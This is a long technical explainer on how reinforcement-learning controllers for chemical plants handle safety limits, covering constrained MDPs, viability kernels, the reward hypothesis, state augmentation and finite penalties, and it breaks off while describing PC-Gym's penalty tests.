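# Constraint handling in reinforcement learning for safety-critical industrial control

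## What is a safety constraint when a plant is controlled by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews two uses of it in chemical plants, tuning the settings of conventional controllers and learning a rule that runs the equipment directly. A plant also has limits, such as a reactor's maximum temperature or a cap on a chimney's emissions, and these apply even when exceeding them would earn more reward. Constraint handling is the set of methods for keeping a learned controller within such limits. Staying within a limit can mean several things,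 and a controller can satisfy one meaning while badly failing another.

### The learning loop in a stirred-tank reactor

*PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a library of simulated chemical processes, includes a continuously stirred tank reactor, a standard test case in process control. In the reactor, substance A turns irreversibly into substance B while water in a coiled tube carries heat away. The reactor's *state* is the concentration of A and the temperature. The *action* is the temperature of the cooling water, which the controller can set anywhere from 295 to 302 K (about 22 to 29 °C). A run lasts 25 minutes and has 60 steps, so the controller acts every 25 seconds. In one of the experiments, the reactor's temperature has to stay between 321 and 327 K (about 48 to 54 °C).

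At each step the controller observes the state and picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and a reward comes back. The rule that maps state to action is the *policy*, usually a neural network. In PC-Gym the reward is the negative of the squared gap between the concentration and its target, with an optional charge for abrupt changes in the action. Perfect tracking earns zero and anything else earns less. The *return* adds up the rewards of a run:

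$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{59} \gamma^{t}\, r_{t+1}$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward at the last step counts for about 55% of the same reward at the first. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over many runs with noise and disturbances. This set-up is called a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor, and the next state depends only on the present state and action.

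Rewards commonly leave out the temperature, as this one does. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward for a stirred tank penalizes valve opening with weight 1 and concentration error with weight one million. The policy observes the temperature, but no term of the reward depends on it directly. When Bloor and colleagues trained a policy in PC-Gym on concentration tracking alone, it overshot the temperature band while tracking the changing targets, and they measured a violation probability of about 7%.

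### How PID control and model predictive control treat a limit

Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers dominate the basic layer of plant automation, the layer that holds temperatures, flows and pressures at their targets, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, point out. A PID controller takes the error *e*, the gap between target and measurement, and computes its output as

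$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\, d\tau + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term of a PID controller reacts to the present error. The second reacts to accumulated error, which removes a lasting offset, and the third reacts to how fast the error is changing, which damps overshoot. An engineer tunes the weight of each term. The formula cannot express a limit such as "never above 327 K", so engineers set the target some distance below the limit and add separate alarms and overrides.

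Model predictive control (MPC) does have the slot. At every step the controller starts from the measured state, uses a mathematical model of the plant to predict where different sequences of future actions would lead, and looks for the sequence with the lowest predicted cost, subject to

$$g(x_k) \le 0 \quad \text{for every predicted step } k$$

For the reactor, *g* has two parts, T − 327 and 321 − T. The solver rejects any plan in which T exceeds 327 K, however well it tracks the concentration. The controller applies only the first action of the chosen plan, measures again, and solves the problem again 25 seconds later.

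This guarantee is strong but conditional. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes it as relative to a particular model of the environment, so an error in the model can still let the real temperature exceed its limit. The problem can also become infeasible, because from some states no sequence of actions satisfies every constraint, and the solver then returns no solution. Practitioners therefore often soften the limits, letting the solver violate them for a large penalty. The MPC benchmark in PC-Gym recorded no violations, but it was given a perfect model and the future disturbances.

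In their comparison of the two methods, Reiter and colleagues mark constraint handling as "inherent" in MPC and "hard to achieve" in reinforcement learning. It is hard because a trained policy is a function that maps a state to an action in one pass. In its standard form, it does not predict the next temperature or check a prediction against the 327 K limit. Training does not add this check, because it only maximizes the expected return. Limits on the action itself are easy to enforce, since the programmer can clip the output to between 295 and 302 K. The reactor temperature cannot be clipped in this way because it results from many past actions and from disturbances.

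### Every-step, chance and expected-cost constraints

If the limit is to enter the learning problem, someone has to write it down, and researchers write it in forms that permit very different behaviour. The strictest is the every-step constraint:

$$g(s_t) \le 0 \quad \text{for all } t, \text{ with probability } 1$$

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) calls this an instantaneous constraint. Its example is the torque limit of a robot arm, because exceeding that limit once can ruin the hardware.

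A chance constraint tolerates a stated probability δ of failure. It comes in a per-step version and a whole-run version:

$$P[\,g(s_t) \le 0\,] \ge 1-\delta \ \text{ for each } t \qquad\qquad P[\,g(s_t) \le 0 \text{ for all } t\,] \ge 1-\delta$$

The whole-run version, called a joint chance constraint, is much harder to meet because a 60-step run can fail at any of its 60 steps.

The expected-cost constraint is the one that most of the research uses. It adds to the Markov decision process one or more cost functions, separate from the reward, and caps their expected totals. The result is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

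$$\max_\pi \ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m$$

If the reactor's cost *c* is 1 at each step outside the band and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted total cost is the average number of violating steps per run. This formulation is appealing partly because costs add up as rewards do, so existing algorithms need little change. Most often, they add a penalty weight, called the Lagrange multiplier, that they adjust during training.

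Suppose an engineer sets the cap at 0.6 and tests a policy over 1,000 runs. In 990 of them the temperature never leaves the band, but in the other 10 it stays above 327 K for all 60 steps, the full 25 minutes. The policy still meets the cap, because 600 violating steps in 1,000 runs is an average of 0.6 per run. A second policy would have the same average if it broke the limit for a single step in each of 600 runs, with the violations spread evenly over the 60 steps.

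| Requirement | 10 runs over the limit throughout | 600 runs over the limit for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost: at most 0.6 violating steps per run | satisfies | satisfies |
| Per-step chance: each step in the band with probability 99% | satisfies | satisfies |
| Whole-run chance: 99% of runs entirely in the band | satisfies | fails (40%) |
| Every-step: no violation in any run | fails | fails |

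It is not obvious which policy is worse. Under the whole-run requirement, the better policy is the one that overheats ten reactors for 25 minutes each, but a plant manager might well prefer 600 excursions of 25 seconds. None of the four rows shows how far above 327 K the temperature went, because the cost is 1 at both 328 K and 400 K. A cost that counts degrees over the limit would fix this, but it would still be averaged.

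The forms are still related. A run with any violation has at least one violating step, so the share of runs with a violation can never exceed the average number of violating steps per run. A cap of 0.01 on that average therefore guarantees that at least 99% of runs are clean. The reverse does not hold, since the policy with ten bad runs has 99% clean runs but an average sixty times that cap. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable choice of cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent. A cap of exactly zero turns the expected-cost constraint into the every-step constraint, because a quantity that is never negative averages zero only if it is zero with probability 1. Sampling cannot confirm that a policy meets this cap. Even after 1,000 clean runs, a true violation rate of about 3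 runs in 1,000 is still compatible with the data at the usual 95% confidence.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a version between these, in which the total cost must stay within its budget in every run, with probability 1, not just on average. Ignoring discounting, a budget of two steps would allow the reactor at most 50 seconds over the limit in any run. This would suit wear or heat exposure, where damage builds up over time.

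### Statistical and hard safety, in training and in use

In their 2025 survey, Bloor and colleagues classify safety requirements by how strictly and when a constraint must hold. *Statistical* safety means the constraint holds in expectation, and *hard* safety means it holds at every time step. Either can apply in *training*, while the policy is still exploring, or in *use*, once learning has converged. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, but standard constrained methods mostly offer statistical safety for the finished policy. Bloor and colleagues call satisfaction in expectation "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

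The second distinction matters less if all training takes place in a simulator, where a policy can overheat the reactor thousands of times without doing any damage. It matters a great deal once learning continues on the plant, because a proof that the final policy respects the limit does not show that the policy respected it during the thousands of training steps before that.

Hard safety constraints require accurate models and tolerance for cautious operation, so *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends them only where a single violation would be catastrophic. It considers soft constraints sufficient in simulation, for limits that express preferences, and for violations from which the system recovers. Practitioners do not always follow this advice. Particle accelerators have limits, such as those that protect superconducting magnets,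 where one violation may cause irreversible damage. Yet according to *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), accelerator researchers have so far relied mainly on reward penalties and conservative clipping of actions.

### The viability kernel

A plant can satisfy the every-step constraint in a state where no action can prevent a later violation. Suppose the reactor is at 326 K, one kelvin under its limit, with a lot of unreacted A in the tank. Even when the controller sends its coldest water, at 295 K, the reaction produces heat faster than the coil removes it. The temperature rises to 326.5 K and then, 25 seconds later, to 327.2 K, which is over the limit.

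As a reactor warms, heat removal rises in proportion to temperature, while heat production rises exponentially (European Commission, *MAHBulletin*, a bulletin on lessons from chemical accidents, 2016). Above a certain temperature, the reactor produces heat faster than it can be removed, and the gap keeps widening. Salim and Sharratt (2019), in *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, define a "time of no return" for a reactor that has lost its cooling, after which the reactor will not cool down even if the cooling system recovers.

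Control theorists have a name for the states that are still on the right side of that line. Let *F* be the set of failure states, here every state with a temperature above 327 K. The *viability kernel* is

$$\mathcal{V} = \{\, s_0 : \text{there is a policy such that } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) explains why a controller should keep the system inside the viability kernel, the largest set of states from which it can avoid the failure set *F* indefinitely. A controller that only avoids *F* one step at a time can reach a state from which failure is unavoidable. Once a deterministic system leaves the kernel, it fails within finite time.

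One way to find the kernel is to work up from short horizons. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the states that are safe now, keeps those from which some action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, and repeats. Each round removes states, and the sets shrink towards the kernel. The reactor at 326 K passes the first round, because its next temperature of 326.5 K is still safe, but is removed in the second. MPC has a similar problem because its predictions stop at a fixed horizon. In the PC-Gym benchmark it looks 17 steps ahead, about seven minutes, and a plan can satisfy the constraints for that long yet end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Designers guard against this with an extra constraint on the last predicted state.

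For a plant with random disturbances, *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) counts a state as viable only if some policy avoids failure with probability 1. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no such state, and a chance constraint is then the strongest constraint that can be met.

Accident records show that the gap between normal operation and the edge of the kernel can be narrow or absent. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) report *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concerns an explosion in Jacksonville, Florida, that killed four people and injured 32. According to PCI Magazine's *CSB Releases Final Report on T2 Laboratories Explosion*, an unintended second reaction began above 390 °F (199 °C), only slightly hotter than normal production, and the reactor burst about ten minutes after the first report of a cooling problem. The CSB's *Givaudan Second Investigation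 Update* (2025) gives test results for the contents of a batch reactor that exploded while making caramel colouring. As Chemical Facility Security News (2025) quotes them, the mixture could run away even within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure, so a controller that kept perfectly to that range could not have guaranteed safety.

### Safety, quality and equipment limits

A reactor usually has several limits on the same quantity. Salim and Sharratt distinguish two limits on temperature. The first depends on the chemicals and is the highest temperature at which the reaction mass, without cooling, would still take 24 hours to reach its maximum decomposition rate. The second depends on the vessel's materials, its design temperature and the pressure at which the relief system opens. The plant also has quality limits, such as a band for product concentration, and environmental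 limits, such as emission caps.

The form of a constraint should depend on why the limit exists. A batch slightly outside its concentration band costs money, so an expected-cost constraint is suitable. A vessel rupture is irreversible, so the temperature limits that protect the vessel and the people around it should be enforced at every step, or at least through a whole-run chance constraint with a very small δ.

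Sorting limits this way takes knowledge of the process. The lower bound of 321 K matters for safety, even though it looks like a product quality limit, because a reactor that runs too cold can accumulate unreacted material. If cooling then fails, the temperature rise is proportional to the amount accumulated. A European Commission bulletin lists low operating temperature among the standard starting events for such upsets. It also describes how runaway can result when people tolerate occasional violations of temperature and pressure limits without recognizing them as a sign of danger. An expected-cost cap of 0.6 builds such a tolerance into the controller's objective. This is one reason plants assign the outermost limit to a safety instrumented system with its own sensors, logic and valves, rather than to the controller.

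## Can a single reward function express a safety limit?

The easiest way to give a controller a limit would be to write it into the reward. Standard training methods already maximize a single number, so no special method would be needed if some reward ranked policies exactly as the plant's engineers do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that such a reward always exists. His *reward hypothesis* holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one reward signal.

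Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, took first steps towards testing the hypothesis systematically. They separated the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to the learner, and considered only *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the latest state and action. They proved that some tasks have no such reward. In one example, two states offer the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes it optimal to choose the same action in both states. Nearly all plants have limits, but few need a rule like this one.

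### Szepesvári's two-state example

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a constrained problem small enough to solve by hand. A run starts in one of two states, left or right. In the left state the controller can stay or cross to the right, and in the right state it can only stay. The controller must maximize the average of one reward, r₀, while keeping the average of a second, r₁, at zero or above. In a plant, r₀ could be profit and r₁ the change in an emissions account that must not be overdrawn on average.

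| Start and action | r₀ | r₁ | r₀ + λr₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, cross | 1 | −1 | 1 − λ |
| Right, stay | 1 | 1 | 1 + λ |

Szepesvári sets the discount factor to zero, so only the first step counts. Suppose that 75% of runs start on the left, and let *p* be the probability that the policy stays when it starts there. The two averages are

$$V_0(p) = 0.75\,(1-p) + 0.25 \qquad\qquad V_1(p) = -0.75\,(1-p) + 0.25$$

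The constraint V₁ ≥ 0 requires *p* to be at least 2/3. Since V₀ falls as *p* rises, the best feasible policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. Of the two deterministic policies, always crossing earns 1 but is infeasible because it leaves the account at −0.5 on average. Always staying is feasible but earns only 0.25.

The randomized policy meets the constraint because some runs offset others. A quarter of all runs start on the right and add 1 to the constraint total, while another quarter start on the left, cross, and subtract 1. The best action on the left therefore depends on how often other runs start on the right. If 90% of runs start on the left, the policy has to stay there with probability 8/9, but if no more than half do, it can always cross. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action doesn't depend on how often runs start in each state, because there is always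 one policy that is optimal from every starting state.

### Why the ideal weights give only a tie

Now replace r₀ and r₁ with any single reward *R*. The average return is

$$0.75\,\big[\,p\,R(\text{stay}) + (1-p)\,R(\text{cross})\,\big] + \text{constant}$$

This is a straight line in *p*, so over the interval from 0 to 1 it is highest at one end, unless it is flat, in which case every *p* is equally good. No choice of *R* therefore makes *p* = 2/3 the only optimum. The same is true in larger problems. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that for any reward, each state has a set of optimal actions, and every policy that uses only those actions is optimal, however it mixes them.

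The usual way to combine two objectives is to add them with a weight λ, as in the last column of the table. If λ is below 1, crossing is better than staying, and the trained policy breaks the constraint. If λ is above 1, staying is better, and the policy gives up half the available profit. At λ = 1, the ideal weight, staying and crossing both score 0 and every policy earns 0.5. The randomized policy is optimal, but so is the policy that always crosses, and the combined reward gives the learner no basis for choosing between them. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that ideal weights solve the problem.

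Szepesvári compares the tie to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice breaks even on average whatever she does, but Bob can gain by changing his play unless she also plays uniformly. In the constrained problem, λ corresponds to Bob's strategy, and the right policy is the one whose payoff no change in λ could reduce. Methods that keep adjusting λ during training use this property, but they no longer maximize one fixed reward.

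With *n* constraints, there is always an optimal policy that randomizes in at most *n* states, so a single emissions cap requires a random choice in at most one state. Engineers may still refuse to use such a policy. Szepesvári points out that random choices are hard to justify where people want accountability and explanations, and that pseudorandom numbers help only with reproducing a result. Restricting the search to deterministic policies sacrifices reward and makes the problem harder to solve. Even checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

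### The axioms a constraint can break

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approached the question from the other side and asked which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between lotteries, where each lottery gives probabilities to different histories of observations and actions. Their theorem has five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility:

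- *Completeness*: any two lotteries can be compared.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: if A is preferred to B, then a coin toss between A and C is preferred to the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is preferred to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, sets how much a preference between two futures shrinks when the same step comes before both. A set of preferences satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, ranks lotteries the same way.

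Bowling and colleagues give an example showing that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity. The three outcomes in Szepesvári's table violate the same two axioms if any lottery that meets the constraint is preferred to any that does not. Staying on the left is preferred to crossing because only crossing breaks the constraint. When each is mixed equally with a start on the right, staying gives an average profit of 0.5 and crossing gives 1. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

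The three outcomes, from best to worst, are starting on the right, staying on the left, and crossing. Every mixture of the best and the worst earns a profit of 1. The mixture is feasible and better than staying if the best outcome has a probability of at least one half, and infeasible and worse otherwise. Because the preference jumps at one half, no mixture is exactly as good as staying, as continuity would require.

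*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) ties this question to the need for randomness. An expected reward is linear in mixtures, so it satisfies the independence axiom and always has a deterministic optimum. A constrained goal may violate the axiom and have no deterministic optimum.

### What Skalse and Abate prove

Skalse and Abate count a task as expressible only if some Markov reward puts *all* policies in the right order. Making only the right policy optimal is a weaker requirement. A reward can always do this for a deterministic policy by giving 0 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other, but whoever writes that reward must already know the policy. Skalse and Abate also point out that training on a complex problem rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly too.

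By that standard, a single reward can express a combination of several objectives only if a fixed weighted sum of them can. Constraints do not meet this condition. Skalse and Abate's version ranks policies below the safety threshold by safety alone and policies above it by reward alone. In the two-state example, policies therefore improve as *p* rises to 2/3 and get worse after that, which no straight line can reproduce. The exceptions are trivial cases in which no policy exceeds the threshold, every policy meets it, or the two objectives rank all policies identically.

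Their second result concerns attitudes to risk. Suppose a plant manager prefers a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the second has the higher average. Economists model this preference with a utility that flattens as the total grows, such as its square root. The first unit earned then adds 1 to utility and the second only 0.41. A Markov reward cannot assign different values to the same step in this way, because it does not depend on how much the controller has already earned. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of 0.5 or more, two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs identically can differ only in scale and by a constant. The standard risk-averse utilities all change the total in ways that go beyond this. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those the plant could never produce,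 and the restriction disappears in some special environments.

A third class of tasks relates to the viability kernel, the set of states from which failure is still avoidable. Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it concerns what the controller could do, and they give the example of never entering a state from which an unsafe state can be reached quickly. An ordinary reward can express such a task for any one known environment, but no single reward can express it for all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. An engineer could work out the kernel of a particular reactor and then penalize leaving it, but the penalty would be wrong for a reactor with weaker cooling.

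### "Safety first" as a reward with two numbers

Some engineers would say that a vessel rupture has no exchange rate with profit at all. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, turn this into an axiom called Safety First. It applies if some outcome is so bad that any lottery giving it a positive probability, however small, is worse than every lottery made up only of safe outcomes. Such an outcome violates continuity. If the preferences are otherwise complete, transitive and independent, and continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, then no single number can represent them but two can:

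$$u(\text{safe outcome}) = (0,\ u') \qquad\qquad u(\text{unsafe outcome}) = (-1,\ 0)$$

Here u′ is an ordinary utility for safe outcomes. The averages are compared *lexicographically*. The first number, the probability of safety minus 1, decides the comparison unless there is a tie, in which case the second number does.

The lexicographic ordering keeps independence, so it avoids the awkward features of Szepesvári's problem. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, in finite problems with discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state. They also compare the ordering with the alternatives on a path-planning task in which the shortest route to a target crosses part of an unsafe region. Adding a penalty or allowing a small amount of risk produces the shortest route. The lexicographic ordering and a constraint with zero tolerance both produce the longer path around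 the region.

Shakerinava and colleagues caution that the ordering suits only objectives that cannot be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice. It ranks a policy with a rupture probability of 1.0 in a million above one with 1.1 in a million, even if the safer policy halves production. On a plant where a large enough disturbance can cause failure at any operating point, no policy is perfectly safe, so following the ordering would mean giving up output for ever smaller gains in safety, and could well end in shutting the plant down. Shakerinava and colleagues also accept that a simpler scalar reward may be enough for a specific task when the environment is known and fixed.

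### Is a constraint that breaks the axioms a rational goal?

Bowling and colleagues prove the reward hypothesis for goals that satisfy their axioms. They do not regard constrained problems as a refutation, because a preference that violates independence or continuity falls outside what they mean by goals and purposes.

This reply is partly convincing for a vessel's temperature limit. The preference reversed in the two-state example because lucky starts on the right made crossing acceptable on the left, but no engineer would let one batch overheat because other batches had run unusually cool. If an expected-cost constraint allows that, it poorly describes what the engineer wants, and the broken axiom reflects that mismatch. An emissions permit that caps a yearly average, however, is meant to let weeks of low emissions offset weeks of high emissions, and the operator has to comply whether or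 not the cap is a rational preference in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

### Putting the remaining budget into the state

A second reply is to accept the proofs but change the state. Markov rewards cannot express risk aversion because the state does not record what has already happened. If the controller observes its total so far, the reward for each step can be the increase in utility, which makes the square-root utility easy to express. Adding a record of the past to the state also works for some safety limits.

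Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining safety budget *z* to the state. It starts at the full budget *d*, and each step subtracts that step's safety cost *l*. Without discounting,

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - l(s_t, a_t), \qquad \tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & z_t \ge 0 \\ -\infty & z_t < 0 \end{cases}$$

The reactor has a budget of two steps per run above 327 K. Without *z*, its state can be the same at the first violation as at the third, so no Markov reward can penalize only the third. With *z* in the state, the reward can differ between them, and the policy can become more cautious as the budget runs down. Sootla and colleagues prove that if the enlarged problem has an optimal policy with a finite score, that policy is also optimal for the original problem when the budget must hold in every run with probability 1. *Reinforcement Learning with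 Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) had reached a similar equivalence by counting units of damage.

No computer can train on an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues used a large finite one. They tested policies from five training runs on 100 trajectories each. On a pendulum task, their method kept every trajectory within the budget, while two methods that constrain only the average produced trajectories that exceeded it. On a double pendulum, those two methods learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, much as Szepesvári's runs offset one another. When Sootla and colleagues left the budget out of the state on that task, the policy used far less of the budget than allowed and performed worse. On harder navigation tasks, a few trajectories still broke the limit, so the theorem's guarantee did not fully hold under the approximation. The method also does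 nothing to prevent violations during training, and the theory covers only one constraint.

A budget that starts afresh in each run does not help with Szepesvári's problem, because it cannot record what happens in other runs. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) uses the budget state for average constraints as well, but the average still has to be imposed as a constraint. What does help is an account that never resets. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, study a controller that runs indefinitely and has to satisfy a constraint on its long-run average. They put the running total of violations *z* into the state and use one fixed reward:

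$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The function Φ is zero until the account is overdrawn, then rises slowly at first and linearly after that. The agent therefore receives a penalty for deepening the overdraft and a reward for reducing it, and the bounded slope prevents any single step from dominating. Over a run, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, so the total reward differs from the original only by the final value of Φ.

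If Szepesvári's problem were repeated many times, such a controller could cross whenever it had credit and stay otherwise. It would cross in about a third of its left starts, as the randomized policy does, but without choosing at random. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total violation after *T* steps grows no faster than about √T, so the average violation per step shrinks towards zero. Their proof assumes a finite number of states and actions and a known margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. The bound allows large early violations if later steps make up for them.

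### Which results apply to which form of constraint

The negative results (Szepesvári's example, the violations of independence and continuity, and Skalse and Abate's theorem on constraints) all concern expected-cost constraints, which cap an average over many runs. Yu and colleagues' positive result also concerns a cap on an average, but over one endless run.

Chance constraints have the same difficulty, because a probability is the average of a quantity that is 1 when a run fails and 0 when it does not. Suppose a cautious policy never exceeds 327 K and earns a reward of 50 per run, while a faster one exceeds it in 2% of runs and earns 60. If at most 1% of runs may fail, the best combination of the two is to choose between them with a fair coin before each run, which earns 55 on average. A penalty of 500 per failed run makes the two policies tie at 50, and under any other penalty one of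 them scores higher. Adding a flag to the state that records whether the run has already failed lets a Markov reward penalize each failed run only once, but the two policies still tie at a penalty of 500.

A single reward can in principle express a limit that must hold at every step, provided some policy can meet it. Under suitable conditions, even a finite penalty is sufficient if it is large enough. Because no run may ever break the limit, good runs cannot make up for bad ones, and each action in each state is either permitted or forbidden. Removing the forbidden actions leaves an ordinary Markov decision process with a deterministic optimum. In the two-state example, a rule that r₁ must never be negative forbids crossing, so the controller always stays, whatever share of runs starts on the left. Sootla and colleagues' theorem covers this case as a budget of zero, as well as larger budgets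 that must hold in every run. The Safety First ordering gives the same answer whenever some policy can satisfy the limit with certainty. When none can, it minimizes the probability of failure, whereas a chance constraint only requires that probability to stay within a tolerated level δ.

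## Why does a penalty for violations not guarantee safety?

Engineers most often give a learned controller a limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks the limit, then running an ordinary training algorithm. This can exactly enforce a limit that must hold at every step, and Massiani and colleagues proved the conditions under which it does. Their theorem is the strongest argument for penalties, but many of the ways penalties fail on a plant come from not meeting those conditions.

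### When a finite penalty is enough

The theorem applies to a deterministic system, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Once such a system leaves the viability kernel it is bound to fail, and Massiani and colleagues assume that it does so within a fixed number of steps, $T_f$, whatever the controller does. The controller can still collect rewards during those steps, but then it pays the penalty *p* and the run ends. If *p* is large enough, even the best run that ends in failure scores less than the controller could earn safely from the least favourable state in the kernel, so no optimal policy ever leaves. Any *p* above this value is sufficient:

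$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[\, R_{\text{out}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{\,T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{leave}}-R_{\text{stay}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right]$$

$R_{\text{out}}$ is the highest reward available outside the kernel, so the first term is the most reward a run can collect once a violation is unavoidable. $R_{\text{leave}}$ is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the kernel, and $R_{\text{stay}}$ is the lowest for a step that ends inside it. $V_{\min}$ is the best safe return from the least favourable state in the kernel. The factor in front compensates for discounting, because the penalty can arrive up to $T_f$ steps late.

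Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and $V_{\min}$ is 0. If failure follows within 10 steps, the bracket is 7.97 and $\gamma^{10}$ is 0.35, so a penalty of about 23 is sufficient. If failure can take 60 steps, the bracket rises only to 11.1, but $\gamma^{60}$ is 0.0018, so the sufficient penalty is about 6,200. At the moment the controller leaves the kernel, discounting reduces a penalty 60 steps away to less than a five-hundredth of its size. With a discount factor of 0.99, the sufficient penalty for the 60-step case would be about 86.

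In theory, making a penalty much larger than necessary does no harm. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so raising it does not change which safe policy is best.

The rest of the reward also affects how large the penalty has to be. Massiani and colleagues simulated a simple satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When they rewarded only the target state, any penalty above zero was enough. When they gave a reward of 1 for being near the target height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect rewards while passing through that height on its way to failure. A third version subtracted 1 for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster, and it needed a penalty of 136. When staying safe incurs such deductions, failing early can give a higher total reward. Massiani and colleagues also suggest penalizing the earlier of two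 states that lead to the same failure, which shortens $T_f$. In the stirred-tank reactor, that would mean penalizing the loss of cooling margin before the temperature reaches 327 K.

### How the assumptions fail on a plant

An engineer can rarely calculate $p^\star$, because the formula requires the viability kernel and a bound on the time to failure. That bound may not exist in the engineer's model. In a smooth model, a reactor that starts just past its tipping point can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time before it runs away. Massiani and colleagues reply that real systems often fail within a bounded time, even where a useful smooth model predicts otherwise.

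Setting a very large penalty as a precaution causes problems in training. Massiani and colleagues themselves warn of poor exploration and numerical problems. According to *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a constrained training method, large penalty weights can make training updates noisier and the policy too cautious. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) derives a theoretical bound for the weight and tests values above and below it in a simulated task where agents should use as few control actions as possible. Agents violated the constraint more often when the weight was about a tenth of the bound, while at ten times the bound they satisfied the constraint but used more actions.

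Random disturbances weaken the penalty because the controller responds to the average penalty. If a risky action leads to failure one time in 100, the expected penalty is a hundredth of *p*, and *p* has to be about 100 times larger to deter it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes a similar assumption about the time to failure and sketches a version for random systems. This version assumes that once the controller has taken an action that even the best later decisions cannot make acceptably safe, the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps is at least some value *q*. On a plant where failure requires a rare coincidence of faults, *q* may be tiny. If a large enough disturbance can push the reactor over its limit from any state, every policy incurs the penalty sometimes. The weight then determines how much reward the controller will give up to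 reduce risk, and with any tolerated risk above zero, the ties between policies from Szepesvári's example reappear.

A rare failure may never occur in training. In the main PC-Gym benchmarks, each policy trains for 50,000 steps, which is about 830 runs for the reactor. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, there is a 92% chance that training never includes it, and the size of the penalty then makes no difference. If the failure does occur, it distorts the learner's estimate. A penalty of 6,200 with a probability of 1 in 10,000 averages 0.62 per run, but its standard deviation is 62. Doubling the penalty doubles both figures, so it doesn't make learning easier. The learner also has to break the limit to discover the penalty, which rules out this kind of trial and error on a real vessel.

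The theorem also assumes exact optimization. When a neural network estimates the values, an update that lowers the estimate for an unsafe state can also change the estimates for safe states, so the two groups are no longer cleanly separated. Massiani and colleagues consider it an open question whether a finite penalty still ensures safety in this case.

### What PC-Gym's violation rates count

In October 2024, Bloor and colleagues tested a penalty for leaving the stirred-tank reactor's temperature band. They subtracted the amount by which the state exceeded each limit, multiplied by a weight λ:

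$$r_{\text{con}} = r - \lambda \sum_i \max(0,\, g_i)$$

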